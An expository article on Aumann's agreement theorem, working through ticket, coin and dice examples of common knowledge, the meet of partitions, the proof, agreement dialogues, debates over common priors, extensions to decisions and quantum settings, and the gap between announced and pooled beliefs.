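# Aumann's Agreement Theorem and Communication Between Agents with Different Concepts

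## What does Aumann's agreement theorem say, and why is it true?

Aumann's agreement theorem is a result in probability theory about two people who start from the same beliefs and then learn different things. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if both revise their beliefs correctly, and their resulting estimates of an event's probability are completely open between them, then the two estimates are equal. Such people, he wrote, "cannot agree to disagree". Aumann, a mathematician, published the four-page paper "with some diffidence" because he thought the result trivial once one had the right framework. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, recall that in the summer of 1977 neither they nor their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow, could believe it.

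Disagreement of the kind the theorem rules out is common. Two doctors can hear each other's opinions, respect each other, and still disagree. This would be impossible if the theorem's conditions held, so at least one of them must fail. The mathematics assumes from the start that both people can represent the event and understand what the other's probability refers to, so this condition is easy to overlook. If a doctor tells a patient that there is a 70% chance of a disease the patient has never heard of, the patient hears the number but doesn't know what it refers to. Two people may also describe the same situation with different variables, or use concepts they learned from different experience. Whether they would still have to agree in those cases is a harder question than the one Aumann answered, and the answer depends on exactly how his theorem works.

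### States, events and information

A box holds four tickets, numbered 1 to 4. Tickets 1 and 4 win a prize. A host draws one ticket at random. She tells Ann only whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and tells Ben only whether it is 4. Each knows what kind of hint the other gets. In this example, the host has drawn ticket 2. The four possibilities and the two kinds of hint come from Aumann's paper, but the tickets are added here.

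The *state space* is the set of all ways the world could be in a model. Here it has four members, one for each ticket. An *event* is a set of states, so "the ticket wins" is the event A = {1, 4}. Each agent (anyone or anything that holds beliefs) has an *information partition*, which divides the state space into cells. The agent learns only which cell contains the true state. Ann's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Ben's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}.

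Before the host gave any hints, Ann and Ben both thought each ticket equally likely. The probability distribution they shared before receiving their private information is the *common prior*, written P. An agent's *posterior* for an event is the probability the agent assigns to it after updating on their information. By Bayes' rule, this is the share of the prior probability in the agent's cell C that belongs to the event.

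P(A given C) = P(A and C) / P(C)

Ann is in the cell {1, 2}, where one of the two tickets wins, so her posterior is 1/2. Ben is in {1, 2, 3}, where one of the three tickets wins, so his is 1/3. They disagree, and both know it. Ann knows that Ben's posterior is 1/3 because he would be in the cell {1, 2, 3} whether the ticket is 1 or 2. Ben knows that Ann's is 1/2 whichever hint she got, since each of her cells contains one winner and one loser.

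Two people with the same prior can reason perfectly, know each other's posteriors, and still disagree. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires more than each person knowing the other's posterior.

### Common knowledge and the meet

A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class where every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may believe that she alone knows. If one student mentions the delay aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge. Morris Friedell gave the idea a mathematical treatment before the philosopher David Lewis analysed it in 1969. Aumann came to it independently and gave it the form that economists now use.

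That form replaces an endless list of conditions with one that anybody can check. An agent knows an event E when the agent's cell lies wholly inside E, because E is then true at every state the agent still thinks possible. The event "Ben's posterior is 1/3" is true on tickets 1, 2 and 3, so it is the event {1, 2, 3}. Ann knows it, since her cell {1, 2} lies inside it. But Ben can't rule out ticket 3. If the ticket were 3, Ann's cell would be {3, 4}, which is not wholly inside {1, 2, 3}, and she would think it possible that Ben had seen the 4 and was certain of a win. So Ben does not know that Ann knows his posterior. Common knowledge would require him to know this, so the disagreement is not common knowledge.

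To trace the chain in general, we start with Ann's cell containing the true state. We add every cell of Ben's that overlaps it, then every cell of Ann's that overlaps the enlarged set, and continue alternating until there is nothing new to add. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, pictures an ant on a diagram with one partition drawn above the other. The ant can walk anywhere inside a cell and can move from any state to the same state in the other partition, but it cannot cross a cell's wall.

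Her example has six states. One agent's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}, and the other's are {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5} and {6}. An ant that starts at 1 can walk to 3 within the first agent's cell {1, 2, 3}, then to 4 within the second agent's cell {3, 4}, then to 5 within the first agent's cell {4, 5}. It can never reach 6, because 6 is a cell by itself in both partitions. The ant's territories are therefore {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {6}.

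These territories form a partition of their own, called the *meet* of the two agents' partitions. One partition refines another if each of its cells fits inside a single cell of the other, so that it carries at least as much information. The meet is the finest partition that both agents' partitions refine. Both refine the division into territories because the ant can reach every part of any cell it enters, so each territory is a union of whole cells for each agent. No finer division would work, because any set of states that contains the starting point and doesn't cut through either agent's cells must include the first agent's cell around that point, then all of the other agent's cells that overlap it, and so on until it includes the whole territory.

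An event E is common knowledge exactly when it contains the cell of the meet that includes the true state. Ann knows E when E contains every state the ant can reach inside her present cell. She knows that Ben knows E when E also contains every state the ant can reach after one hop, because those are the states she thinks Ben might consider possible. Each further "knows that" allows the ant one more hop. The whole endless list therefore holds if and only if E contains every state the ant can reach in any number of hops, and those states make up the cell of the meet.

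In the ticket example, the ant can reach every ticket, because it can move from 2 to 3 inside Ben's cell and from 3 to 4 inside Ann's. The meet therefore has one cell, {1, 2, 3, 4}, and only what is true on all four tickets is common knowledge. It is common knowledge that Ann's posterior is 1/2, since it is 1/2 on every ticket. It is not common knowledge that Ben's posterior is 1/3, because on ticket 4 it would be 1.

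### The theorem and its proof

Aumann's agreement theorem applies to two agents, Ann and Ben, who have a common prior. For any event A, if it is common knowledge at the true state that Ann's posterior for A is q₁ and Ben's is q₂, then q₁ = q₂.

For the proof, let M be the cell of the meet that holds the true state. Since both agents' partitions refine the meet, M is a union of Ann's cells that do not overlap; call them C₁, C₂ and so on up to Cₖ. It is common knowledge that her posterior is q₁, which means that her posterior is q₁ at every state in M, and so in every one of these cells. For each cell Cⱼ, then,

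P(A and Cⱼ) = q₁ × P(Cⱼ).

Add these equations up over all her cells in M. The left sides add up to P(A and M), because the cells cover M without overlapping. The right sides add up to q₁ × P(M). Hence

P(A and M) = q₁ × P(M), or q₁ = P(A given M).

The same argument applies to Ben. M is also a union of his cells, his posterior is q₂ in all of them, and the same sum gives q₂ = P(A given M). Both posteriors equal P(A given M), so they are equal, which completes the proof.

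The idea behind it is that an average of equal numbers is that same number. The probability of A over M is a weighted average of Ann's posteriors in her cells, and also of Ben's posteriors in his. If Ann's posteriors are all equal and Ben's are all equal, then both must equal that overall probability. In the ticket example, only Ann's posterior is constant. The probability of a win over all four tickets is 1/2, and Ann's posterior is 1/2 in both of her cells. Ben's is 1/3 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, which also averages to 1/2, but his posterior is not 1/2 in either cell. It can differ from Ann's only because it varies across M, which means it is not common knowledge.

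The proof requires both agents to have the same prior probability function P. This common prior is the assumption that critics have most often questioned. The agents can have different evidence, and neither needs to know what evidence the other had. The proof changes little when there are infinitely many states. Mathematicians then replace partitions with σ-algebras, which are collections of the events that an agent's information can settle, and *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) restates the theorem in that form.

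### How agents come to agree

The theorem gives a condition under which agents cannot disagree, but it doesn't cover how they would reach that condition. *We can't disagree forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes a process for reaching it, in which the agents take turns announcing their posteriors. After each announcement, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have announced a different number, then updates their own posterior. The agents share only these numbers, not their reasons or evidence.

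Ann and Ben can do this with the tickets. Ann first says 1/2. She would have said this on any ticket, so Ben learns nothing, and he replies with 1/3. This rules out ticket 4, because he would have said 1 on that ticket. Ann already knew that the ticket was low, so she says 1/2 again. This time Ben learns something, because if she had been told "high", she would have concluded from his 1/3 that the ticket was number 3 and said 0. Ben can now rule out ticket 3, which leaves him with {1, 2}, so he also says 1/2, and further announcements will not change either estimate.

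Such a conversation must always end because, as Aaronson (2015) explains in *Common Knowledge and Aumann’s Agreement Theorem*, every announcement that teaches the listener something splits at least one cell. Ideal reasoners never forget, so split cells do not rejoin, and a finite set of states allows only finitely many splits. Counting cells also limits the number of informative announcements, since each one publicly rules out at least one of the cells that the speaker might have started in. If Ann starts with n₁ cells and Ben with n₂, at most n₁ − 1 of hers and n₂ − 1 of his can be ruled out, because the true ones always remain. Liang gives the resulting bound as fewer than n₁ + n₂ steps. The ticket conversation had two informative announcements, Ben's 1/3 and Ann's second 1/2, which is the maximum when each person starts with two cells.

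Once the announcements stop ruling out states, Ann's posterior is constant across the remaining states, and so is Ben's. Both posteriors are then common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

Although the conversation must end in agreement, it can take many paths to get there. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that almost any finite sequence of announced probabilities could begin a conversation between two rational people with a common prior. The only exceptions are sequences in which an announcement of 0 or 1 is followed by a different number, because a rational speaker who is certain has information that settles the question, and a rational listener must accept it at once. The two speakers can each repeat a different number for any finite number of rounds and then suddenly agree. Even when their numbers match, the conversation may not be over. In one example that Geanakoplos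 and Polemarchakis construct, each speaker announces 1/4 twice, and then both move to 3/4.

A biased coin illustrates the same point with simple numbers. Half of the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time, and the other half land tails 90% of the time. An assistant draws a coin at random and flips it twice. He shows Ann the result of one flip, chosen at random, then chooses again at random from the same two flips and shows Ben the result. Each knows which flip they saw, but not whether the other saw the same one. The event in question is that the coin favours heads. Both see heads, so each now gives the event a probability of 90%.

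They agree, then, before anyone has spoken. But for all Ann knows, Ben saw tails and is at 10%, so the agreement is not common knowledge. She announces 90%, and Ben infers that she saw heads. How much should this move him? If the coin favours heads, his own flip had a 0.9 chance of heads. Given that, hers was certain to be heads if they saw the same flip and had a 0.9 chance if they saw different ones, which averages 0.95. The product is 0.855. If the coin favours tails, the matching figures are 0.1 for his flip and 0.55 for hers (halfway between 1 and 0.1), with a product of 0.055. The two kinds of coin were equally common to begin with, so Ben's new posterior is

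0.855 / (0.855 + 0.055) ≈ 0.94.

Ben announces 94%. He would have announced 50% if he had seen tails, so Ann learns that he saw heads, does the same calculation, and also arrives at 94%. The figure is now common knowledge and they stop, without finding out whether they had seen one flip or two. Their *pooled belief*, the probability they would assign if they combined all their private information, would have been 90% if they had seen one flip and nearly 99% if they had seen two.

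Each person uses the other's number as evidence about what the other saw. This differs from compromise, in which each side gives a little ground. In the coin example, two people who both started at 90% ended up above it. Aaronson draws the consequence that an ideal reasoner should not be able to predict in which direction the other person's next opinion will differ, on average, from her own. Just after Ann announces her 90%, she sees a 91% chance that Ben also saw heads and will say 94%, and a 9% chance that he saw tails and will say 50%. With unrounded figures, the average of what she expects to hear is exactly 90%. In human arguments, people can usually tell beforehand on which side of their own opinion a friend's next remark will fall.

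The bound on the number of steps grows with the number of cells, so it is of little use when there are very many states. Agents can communicate much less if they only need to agree approximately. Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two agents can, with high probability, bring their expectations of a quantity between 0 and 1 within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows.

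### Observables and latent variables

The theorem applies both to facts that someone can observe and to facts that people can only infer. The host can look at the ticket and see whether it wins, but nobody in the coin example can see which kind of coin it is, so Ann and Ben have to infer this from the flips. Aumann's own illustration also requires inference. Two people take every value of a coin's chance of heads to be equally likely, and each makes one private toss. The one who gets heads gives a probability of 2/3 that the next toss will be heads, and the one who gets tails gives 1/3. When they exchange these figures, each can work out the other's toss, and both revise their probability to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, a figure of 2/3 does not reveal the evidence behind it, because three heads in four tosses also give 2/3. They may then have to exchange figures for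 several rounds.

In such examples, the tosses are *observables*, variables whose values an agent can record directly. The coin's chance of heads is a *latent variable*, an unobserved variable that an agent's model uses to explain or summarise its observables.

A die shows the distinction more clearly. The face that comes up on each roll is an observable, and anyone at the table can write it down. Suppose a player thinks the die is either fair or weighted so that six comes up half the time, with equal probability. No face shows whether the die is weighted, but the player uses the two possibilities to predict rolls. Before any roll, the probability of a six is 1/3, the average of 1/6 and 1/2. Suppose the first roll is a six. A weighted die gives that result three times as often as a fair one, so the probability that the die is weighted rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the probability of a six on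 the next roll rises to 5/12, or about 42%.

The first roll changed the player's belief about the bias, which affects both rolls, but it had no direct effect on the second roll. If the player knew for certain that the die was weighted, the chance of a six on the next roll would be 1/2 whatever the earlier rolls were. Past rolls therefore help predict future ones only by providing evidence about the latent variable. A player with a long record of rolls can discard it, keep only the probability that the die is weighted, and predict the next roll just as well.

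Concepts also do roughly this for people. Someone who has the concept of a loaded die can summarize a hundred rolls in one short remark, and a listener who has the same concept can infer roughly what the rolls were like. Such a remark poses no special difficulty in Aumann's framework. A state describes the die's bias as well as the rolls, so "the die is weighted" is a set of states like any other event, and both agents' models include it from the start.

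## What must two agents already share for the theorem to apply?

Before either states a number, Ann and Ben both know that the box holds four tickets, that tickets 1 and 4 win, and what kind of hint the other gets. Both also think each ticket is equally likely. Aumann mentions only the common prior and the common knowledge of the posteriors in stating his theorem, but his proof uses everything listed here.

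### The states, the event and the prior

The proof takes M, the cell of the meet that contains the true state, and divides it into Ann's cells and, separately, into Ben's. This is possible only if both agents partition the same set of states. If Ann's model listed the four tickets and Ben's listed only the possible moods of the host, no set would be both a union of Ann's cells and a union of Ben's. There would be no meet, so nothing could be common knowledge in Aumann's sense.

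The agents must also assign probabilities to the same event. The proof ends with both posteriors equal to P(A given M), which requires A to be one set of states. Suppose the host gives Ben no hint, and he has misheard the rules and thinks that only ticket 4 wins. Whichever ticket she draws, he says 1/4 and Ann says 1/2, so both numbers are common knowledge. They have the same prior and neither has miscalculated, yet they can repeat these numbers to each other forever. They don't really disagree, because Ann's number is the probability of {1, 4} and Ben's is the probability of {4}.

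Aaronson thinks that a common prior resolves ambiguity, since the agents would assign the same probabilities to every possible reading of an ambiguous sentence. In this example, a state would then record what Ben takes "wins" to mean as well as which ticket the host drew. Ann knows that Ben had no hint, so she could work out from his probability of 1/4 which rule he had in mind, but only if his reading is already one of the possibilities in her model.

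The proof uses the common prior when it adds up its equations. If Ann and Ben had different priors, one sum would give Ann's probability of A given M and the other would give Ben's, and these need not be equal. For example, two people who get no hints and give ticket 1 different probabilities will keep disagreeing.

Having the same prior is still not enough. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof needs but his statement of the theorem omits. They include common knowledge of which prior the agents share, common knowledge that both update by Bayes' rule, and common knowledge that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. Lederman shows that if any one of the four is weakened in a natural way, people with the same prior can have different posteriors that are common knowledge. The assumption about Bayes'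 rule matters because the proof sets Ann's posterior equal to P(A given C) in every cell C inside M, including the cells she is not in. If she would have updated differently in one of those cells, the equation for that cell fails, and so does the sum.

### Working back from a number to the evidence

Ben's 1/3 carries evidence only because Ann can rule out the states in which he would have said something else. Aaronson writes this step as an intersection of two sets:

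Ann's new cell = Ann's old cell ∩ {states in which Ben would have said 1/3}

To fill in the second set, Ann needs to know Ben's partition, that is, what he would have observed in each state she still thinks possible and what posterior he would have formed. Aaronson points out that messages between agents who don't know each other's partitions are useless, since neither can tell how to update on them.

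A small change to the ticket example shows why this matters. The host has drawn ticket 2 and told Ann that the number is low. As before, Ben says 1/3. But suppose Ann doesn't know whether the host answered "Is it ticket 4?" or "Is it ticket 1?" for Ben. If the question was about ticket 4, she learns nothing new from Ben's answer and stays at 1/2. If it was about ticket 1, his 1/3 means that the ticket isn't number 1. Ann can then conclude that it is ticket 2, which loses, so she should drop to 0.

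Aumann recognised that his model assumes common knowledge of the partitions, but he argued that this "constitutes no loss of generality". He wrote that a full description of a state includes how each person gets information in it. If Ann is unsure what kind of hint Ben gets, she is unsure which state she is in, and the model can handle this like any other uncertainty. Aaronson makes the same point in terms of probability, treating the kind of evidence Ben has as a random variable and noting that the common prior gives a probability to each of its values.

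This works in the ticket example. Suppose the host tosses a fair coin to decide which of the two questions to answer for Ben. Both players know this, but only Ben finds out which question she answered. This gives eight equally likely states, one for each combination of a ticket and a question. Ann has heard "low", which leaves her with four. Ben's 1/3 rules out the state in which the ticket is number 1 and the host told him so, because he would then have been certain of a win. Only one of the three remaining states has a winning ticket, so Ann moves from 1/2 to 1/3. She would also have moved to 1/3 if she had heard "high", so Ben learns nothing from her reply, and they agree on 1/3.

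Aaronson considers the objection that a state would have to describe the outside world, what each agent knows about it, what each knows about the other's knowledge, and so on through infinitely many levels, although his model has only finitely many states. He replies that a brain can store only finitely many bits, so most of these combinations cannot occur. But then an agent whose brain holds n bits has to reason about all the possible states of two such brains, which seems to require more than n bits. Aaronson leaves this puzzle unsolved but suggests that it matters less in practice, because only a small part of what is in a brain bears on any one topic. He also thinks the levels soon run out, since people have few ways of learning about each other's opinions of their opinions.

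Another difficulty is that Ann can use only the possibilities in her own model to work back from Ben's number. An economist modelling Ann and Ben can always include Ben's hint in the description of a state, but Ann may not have thought of it. Suppose Ben once worked for a printer and notices that the ticket's perforations match those of a winning batch. If Ann has never considered that perforations could vary, none of her states includes Ben noticing the match. This is *unawareness*, which means having no representation of a possibility, rather than giving it a low probability. Aaronson's random variable does not remove the problem, because it only assigns probabilities to kinds of evidence already on a list.

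Ann might add a general entry for "Ben has noticed something else" and estimate how often tickets win when he states a given probability. She could then learn from his number without knowing what he noticed, but the theorem would no longer guarantee agreement. It requires her estimates to come from the same prior that Ben used when he thought about perforations. If Ben says 90% for reasons unknown to Ann, and she believes such tickets win only 60% of the time while he believes they win 90%, then their priors differ.

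### Should rational agents have the same prior?

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1968 that two people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann noted that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. He did not think the evidence was conclusive, because people may respect one another and still suspect each other of systematic biases, such as those that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described.

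Aaronson defends the common prior by asking what could have made two people's priors differ. Whatever the influence was, perhaps their friends or their kindergarten teachers, we can go back to a time before it, when they had the same prior. The later difference came from different experience, so it is a difference in posteriors. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson pushed this argument back to conception, where only genes could explain a difference. Aaronson then asks how much confidence someone should have in an opinion if, with different genes, they would have held the opposite one.

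Stephen Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, argued that rationality does not require a common prior. The usual axioms of rational choice require a person's beliefs to be consistent with one another, but they do not select one prior, or one set of tastes, as correct. Economists accept that rational people can have different tastes, and Morris saw no better reason to rule out different priors than to rule out different tastes.

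Faruk Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, raised a different problem. In the ticket example, there was a time before the hints when Ann and Ben had no private information. Most people who disagree about politics or medicine were never in that position together. For them, the model's "prior stage" is only a device for describing what they believe now, and Gul argued that it is unclear what sharing a prior at that stage would mean. Aumann replied the same year, in *Common Priors*, that the assumption can be expressed in terms of people's present beliefs. One way to do this is through betting. When there are finitely many states, a common prior exists exactly when there is no bet between the agents that each would expect to profit from, whatever they had learned. This gives the assumption a meaning without a prior stage, but it does not show that rational people must satisfy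 it.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that a rational agent cannot treat their own prior as just one of many they could have had. Consider two astronomers who disagree about the size of the universe only because their priors differ. If both got their priors through ordinary genetic inheritance, the genes each received had nothing to do with the size of the universe, so neither has a reason to trust their own prior over the other's. To keep their prior, an astronomer would have to believe that the process behind it tracked the truth in a way that the process behind the other's did not. Hanson concludes that people who agree closely enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior. People can still disagree about those origins, so the argument does not rule out different priors.

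*Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, observes that it is easy to disagree if priors differ and hard to justify disagreement if they don't, so the debate over common priors matters a great deal. But everyone in that debate is arguing about how much probability to give each state, and assumes that both agents have the same set of states.

### Agreement without a common prior

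Aran Nayebi has shown that agents can reach approximate agreement even if they start with different priors. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) and its revised version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), consider N agents with M tasks. Each task has at most D states and an objective that scores every state between 0 and 1. Each agent has its own prior over the states. The agents exchange messages until, for every task, their expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

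The agents reach agreement by first arriving at a common prior, meaning a single distribution that would give every agent their current posteriors. An agent's posteriors constrain this prior only by fixing the ratios between the probabilities of states in the same cell. But two agents can fix the same ratio differently. In the ticket example, Ann's cell {1, 2} and Ben's cell {1, 2, 3} both fix the ratio between tickets 1 and 2. If Ann thinks ticket 1 is twice as likely as ticket 2 and Ben thinks they are equally likely, no single prior fits both.

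Now suppose Ben learns more, so his cells become {1, 3}, {2} and {4}. Ann's cells fix the ratio of ticket 1 to ticket 2 and of ticket 3 to ticket 4, while Ben's fix only the ratio of ticket 1 to ticket 3. These three ratios can never conflict. For example, if Ann thinks ticket 1 is twice as likely as ticket 2 and the other two ratios are even, the probabilities 2/7, 1/7, 2/7 and 2/7 fit both agents. Nayebi relies on a theorem by Ziv Hellman and Dov Samet, who proved that some common prior must fit once the agents have enough cells between them. For two agents, the required number is D plus the number of cells in the meet. Here that is 4 + 1 = 5, which is exactly the total of Ann's two cells and Ben's three.

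Messages split cells, so a long enough conversation produces such a prior, though it may not be the one either agent started with. Ben still doesn't share Ann's view of tickets 1 and 2, but he has learned enough that he no longer has to compare them.

The number of messages needed depends on the number of states, D. For two agents and one task, Nayebi shows that on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages are enough. If the agents started with a common prior, the number would not depend on D. A task described by thirty yes-or-no features has more than a billion states, so a number of messages proportional to D can be enormous. The table gives the general bounds without constant factors, where ν is the distance between two agents' priors, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each state.

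| Method of reaching agreement | Communication |
|---|---|
| Nayebi's own method | At most MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |
| Any method, in the worst case | At least MN² log(1/ε) bits |
| Methods that leave posteriors sufficiently closer together than the priors were, in the worst case | At least MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Methods that first construct a common prior, with a limit on how informative each bit can be, in the worst case | At least MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits |

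Nayebi proves the lower bound for all methods with an example in which the agents have a common prior, so the bound does not come from differences between priors. Each agent holds a private whole number, and the bits are needed to convey these numbers accurately enough to estimate a scaled sum of them. Nayebi proves that the amount of communication must grow with D only for the methods in the last row, so some other method might avoid that growth.

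Agents with limited computing power fare much worse. Nayebi assumes they can evaluate the objective at any state and draw random samples from one another's priors. His upper bound on the time they need is exponential in D. Even for two agents who share a prior and have a single task with the loose tolerances ε = δ = 1/2, the bound is a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. It applies to one procedure, and a better one might need far fewer steps. But he also proves that any procedure based on this kind of sampling takes exponential time in some cases. If two priors differ only on some very rare state, the agents may have to draw a huge number of samples before that state turns up.

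Nayebi applies these results to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. The agents are people and AI systems, and the objectives are qualities such as honesty and harmlessness. He concludes that agreeing on every human value would be intractable, so developers should focus on a small set of objectives.

The framework drops the common prior but keeps the theorem's other requirements. For each task, all the agents have the same states, the objective is one function defined on those states, and the partitions are common knowledge. Nayebi defends known partitions much as Aumann did, arguing that the states of a joint task will naturally include what the agents know. Agents with limited computing power draw samples from another agent's prior instead of knowing its partition. But each sample is a state, so the agent that draws it must already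 be able to understand it. The bounds therefore measure how hard it is for a person and an AI system to agree on how honest a response is when they already describe responses in the same terms.

### From probabilities to decisions

Michael Bacharach (1985), in *Some Extensions of a Claim of Aumann in an Axiomatic Model of Knowledge*, extended the theorem to disagreements about what should be done between two people who have common knowledge of what each will do. He replaced the prior with a decision rule, which assigns a decision to each set of states that an agent might have as information. Both agents must use the same rule, and the rule must satisfy a version of the *sure-thing principle*. If it assigns the same decision to two sets that do not overlap, it must also assign that decision to their union. For example, someone who would carry an umbrella on learning that a train is late, and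 also on learning that it is on time, should carry it without knowing which is true.

The proof follows Aumann's. If it is common knowledge that Ann's decision is x, then the rule assigns x to each of her cells inside M, so by the sure-thing principle it also assigns x to M. If it is common knowledge that Ben's decision is y, the rule assigns y to M for the same reason. The rule assigns only one decision to each set, so x = y.

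Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum (1990), in *Agreeing to Disagree After All*, objected that M may not be information that any agent could have. In the ticket example, M is the union of Ann's cells {1, 2} and {3, 4}. If a state includes what the host tells Ann, as Aumann's own defence of known partitions requires, then she hears either "low" or "high" in every state in M. To have exactly M as her information, she would have to know that she had heard one of these words without knowing which. The decision rule is supposed to specify what an agent should do given some information, but the proof applies it to information that Ann could never have. A condition on her decision in that case is hard to justify.

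This objection has less force against probabilities, because P(A given M) is well defined for any set M with positive probability, even if no one could have M as their information. In the ticket example, it is also the conditional probability that Ann and Ben actually held before they got their hints. Where there was no such earlier time, the objection becomes close to Gul's complaint about the prior stage.

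Samet (2010) avoided the problem with a principle that compares two people. If Ann knows that Ben is better informed than she is, whatever he may have learned, and knows his decision, she should decide the same. Samet then added a third agent who knows only what is common knowledge, so M is now an actual agent's information. This agent knows that Ann and Ben are both better informed and so must make the same decision as each of them, which is possible only if Ann and Ben have decided the same.

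Tarbush (2011), in *Generalisation of Samet's (2010) agreement theorem*, points out another advantage of this approach. Theorems in Bacharach's tradition need a language rich enough that, for any two of an agent's possible states of information, there is some statement the agent knows to be true in one and knows to be false in the other. Whether agreement follows can therefore depend on how the modeller describes the states. Samet's result does not require such a language.

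Tarbush also extends Samet's theorem to agents with false beliefs, and finds a consequence he calls worrying. Suppose one agent always believes a claim and another always believes its opposite. Under the earlier theorems, they may act differently. But once there is a third agent who has to copy both, they must act the same, even though neither has learned anything. Either their decisions never depended on the claim, which makes the agreement trivial, or the third agent's presence forces them to agree without giving them a reason to.

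### Observations with no ordinary joint distribution

All these probabilistic results rely on ordinary probabilities over the states. In quantum physics, some quantities cannot be measured together, and there may be no ordinary distribution over all their values that matches the results of measuring them separately. Physicists can still write down a distribution by giving some states negative probabilities, as long as every observable event has a probability between 0 and 1.

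*Agreement and Disagreement in a Non-Classical World* (Brandenburger, Contreras-Tejada and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which states 1 to 4 have probabilities 1/4, 1/2, −1/4 and 1/2. The event is {1, 3, 4} and the true state is 1. Alice knows the state exactly, so she gives the event probability 1. Bob knows only that the state is 1, 2 or 3. The probabilities of states 1 and 3 cancel, so he gives the event probability 0. Alice is also certain that his probability is 0. With ordinary probabilities, she could not be certain of the event and also certain that Bob had ruled it out.

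Brandenburger and colleagues show that common knowledge of disagreement remains impossible even with negative probabilities, by essentially Aumann's argument. *Common certainty* is a weaker condition, in which each agent gives probability 1 to the other's posterior, to the other's certainty about their own, and so on. It guarantees agreement with ordinary probabilities but not with negative ones. With negative probabilities, it still guarantees agreement if the agents could tell each other what they are certain of and each could update on it with ordinary probabilities, even if they never do so.

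It is less clear whether anything in nature permits such disagreement. *Observers of quantum systems cannot agree to disagree* (Contreras-Tejada, Scarpa and colleagues, 2021) studies pairs of observers who each choose between two measurements with two possible results. Common certainty of disagreement is possible in some hypothetical systems with correlations stronger than quantum physics allows, but impossible in quantum systems. This suggests that the impossibility of agreeing to disagree might help explain why physics is quantum.

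Leifer and Duarte (2022), in *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, reject that suggestion. They prove that the theorem holds in quantum theory and in every theory in a much broader class, including those with the stronger correlations. Their proof requires common knowledge and agents who update so that the average of their possible new beliefs equals their old one. The standard quantum rule for updating after a measurement does not meet the second requirement, but they argue that this rule describes a physical disturbance as well as a gain in knowledge. They keep Aumann's states and partitions and change only what the agents assign to the states, so his proof carries over almost line by line.

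## Does agreeing on a probability mean that the agents have shared what they know?

Suppose Ann and Ben each roll a fair six-sided die and see only their own. Both roll a 4. Ann considers every face of Ben's die equally likely, so she assigns a probability of 1/6 to the event that the dice match, and Ben does the same. Each would have assigned 1/6 after any roll, so their posteriors are common knowledge before either speaks, and they are equal, as Aumann's theorem requires. Ann and Ben would learn nothing by telling each other "1/6", but if either said "I rolled a 4", the other would know that the dice match.

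Every assumption of the theorem holds in this example. Ann and Ben have the same 36 states, the same prior and the same event, and each knows what the other can see. The theorem guarantees that their beliefs are equal, but not that those beliefs reflect everything either of them has seen.

### Announced and pooled beliefs

The posterior that agents share once their announcements rule out no more states is their *announced belief*. It can differ from their pooled belief.

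Announced belief = P(A given M)

Pooled belief = P(A given Ann's cell ∩ Ben's cell)

M is the cell of the meet that contains the true state once the announcements no longer give Ann or Ben new information. The two cells are the ones they started with. In the dice example, M contains all 36 states and the dice match in six of them, so the announced belief is 1/6. The two starting cells overlap only in the state where both dice show 4, so the pooled belief is 1.

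The announced belief is always the average of the pooled beliefs that are possible within M, weighted by their prior probabilities. Here, the pooled belief is 1 with probability 1/6 and 0 with probability 5/6. The announced belief is therefore right on average, but its expected squared error is 5/36, while the pooled belief has no error.

Crescenzi (2022), in *Learning to agree over large state spaces*, shows that if the speakers would agree at every possible state, no one can learn anything from further messages. If they agree at the true state but would disagree at some other state, someone can still refine their partition. Ann and Ben agree on 1/6 at all 36 states, so they can learn nothing more from each other's messages. In the earlier coin example, they both began at 90% but would have disagreed if one of them had seen tails, so they still had something to learn.

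Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that the beliefs agents reach by announcing probabilities can differ from those they would reach by pooling their information, but that the two coincide for almost all priors. To see why, suppose both dice are slightly uneven and show the faces 1 to 6 with probabilities of 16.1%, 16.3%, 16.6%, 16.8%, 17.0% and 17.2%. If Ann rolls a 4, her probability of a match is 16.8%, the chance that Ben also rolled a 4. No other roll would give her that number, so Ben learns her roll when she announces it. He then knows whether the dice match and can announce a probability of 1 or 0.

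In the fair dice example, Ann's posterior doesn't reveal her cell because all six of her cells give the same posterior. Two cells can do this only if the prior satisfies an exact equation, which a prior chosen at random has probability zero of satisfying. The exception is when Ann is already certain of the answer in both cells, and then it doesn't matter which one she is in. So for almost every prior, Ann's first number either settles the question or reveals her cell.

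This depends on Ben hearing the exact number. If Ann rounds to the nearest whole percentage, she says 17% whether she rolled a 3, 4, 5 or 6. Ben, who also rolled a 4, can then only raise his probability of a match to about 25%. He would have said 25% if he had rolled any of those four numbers, so Ann also moves to 25%, and neither changes their estimate again.

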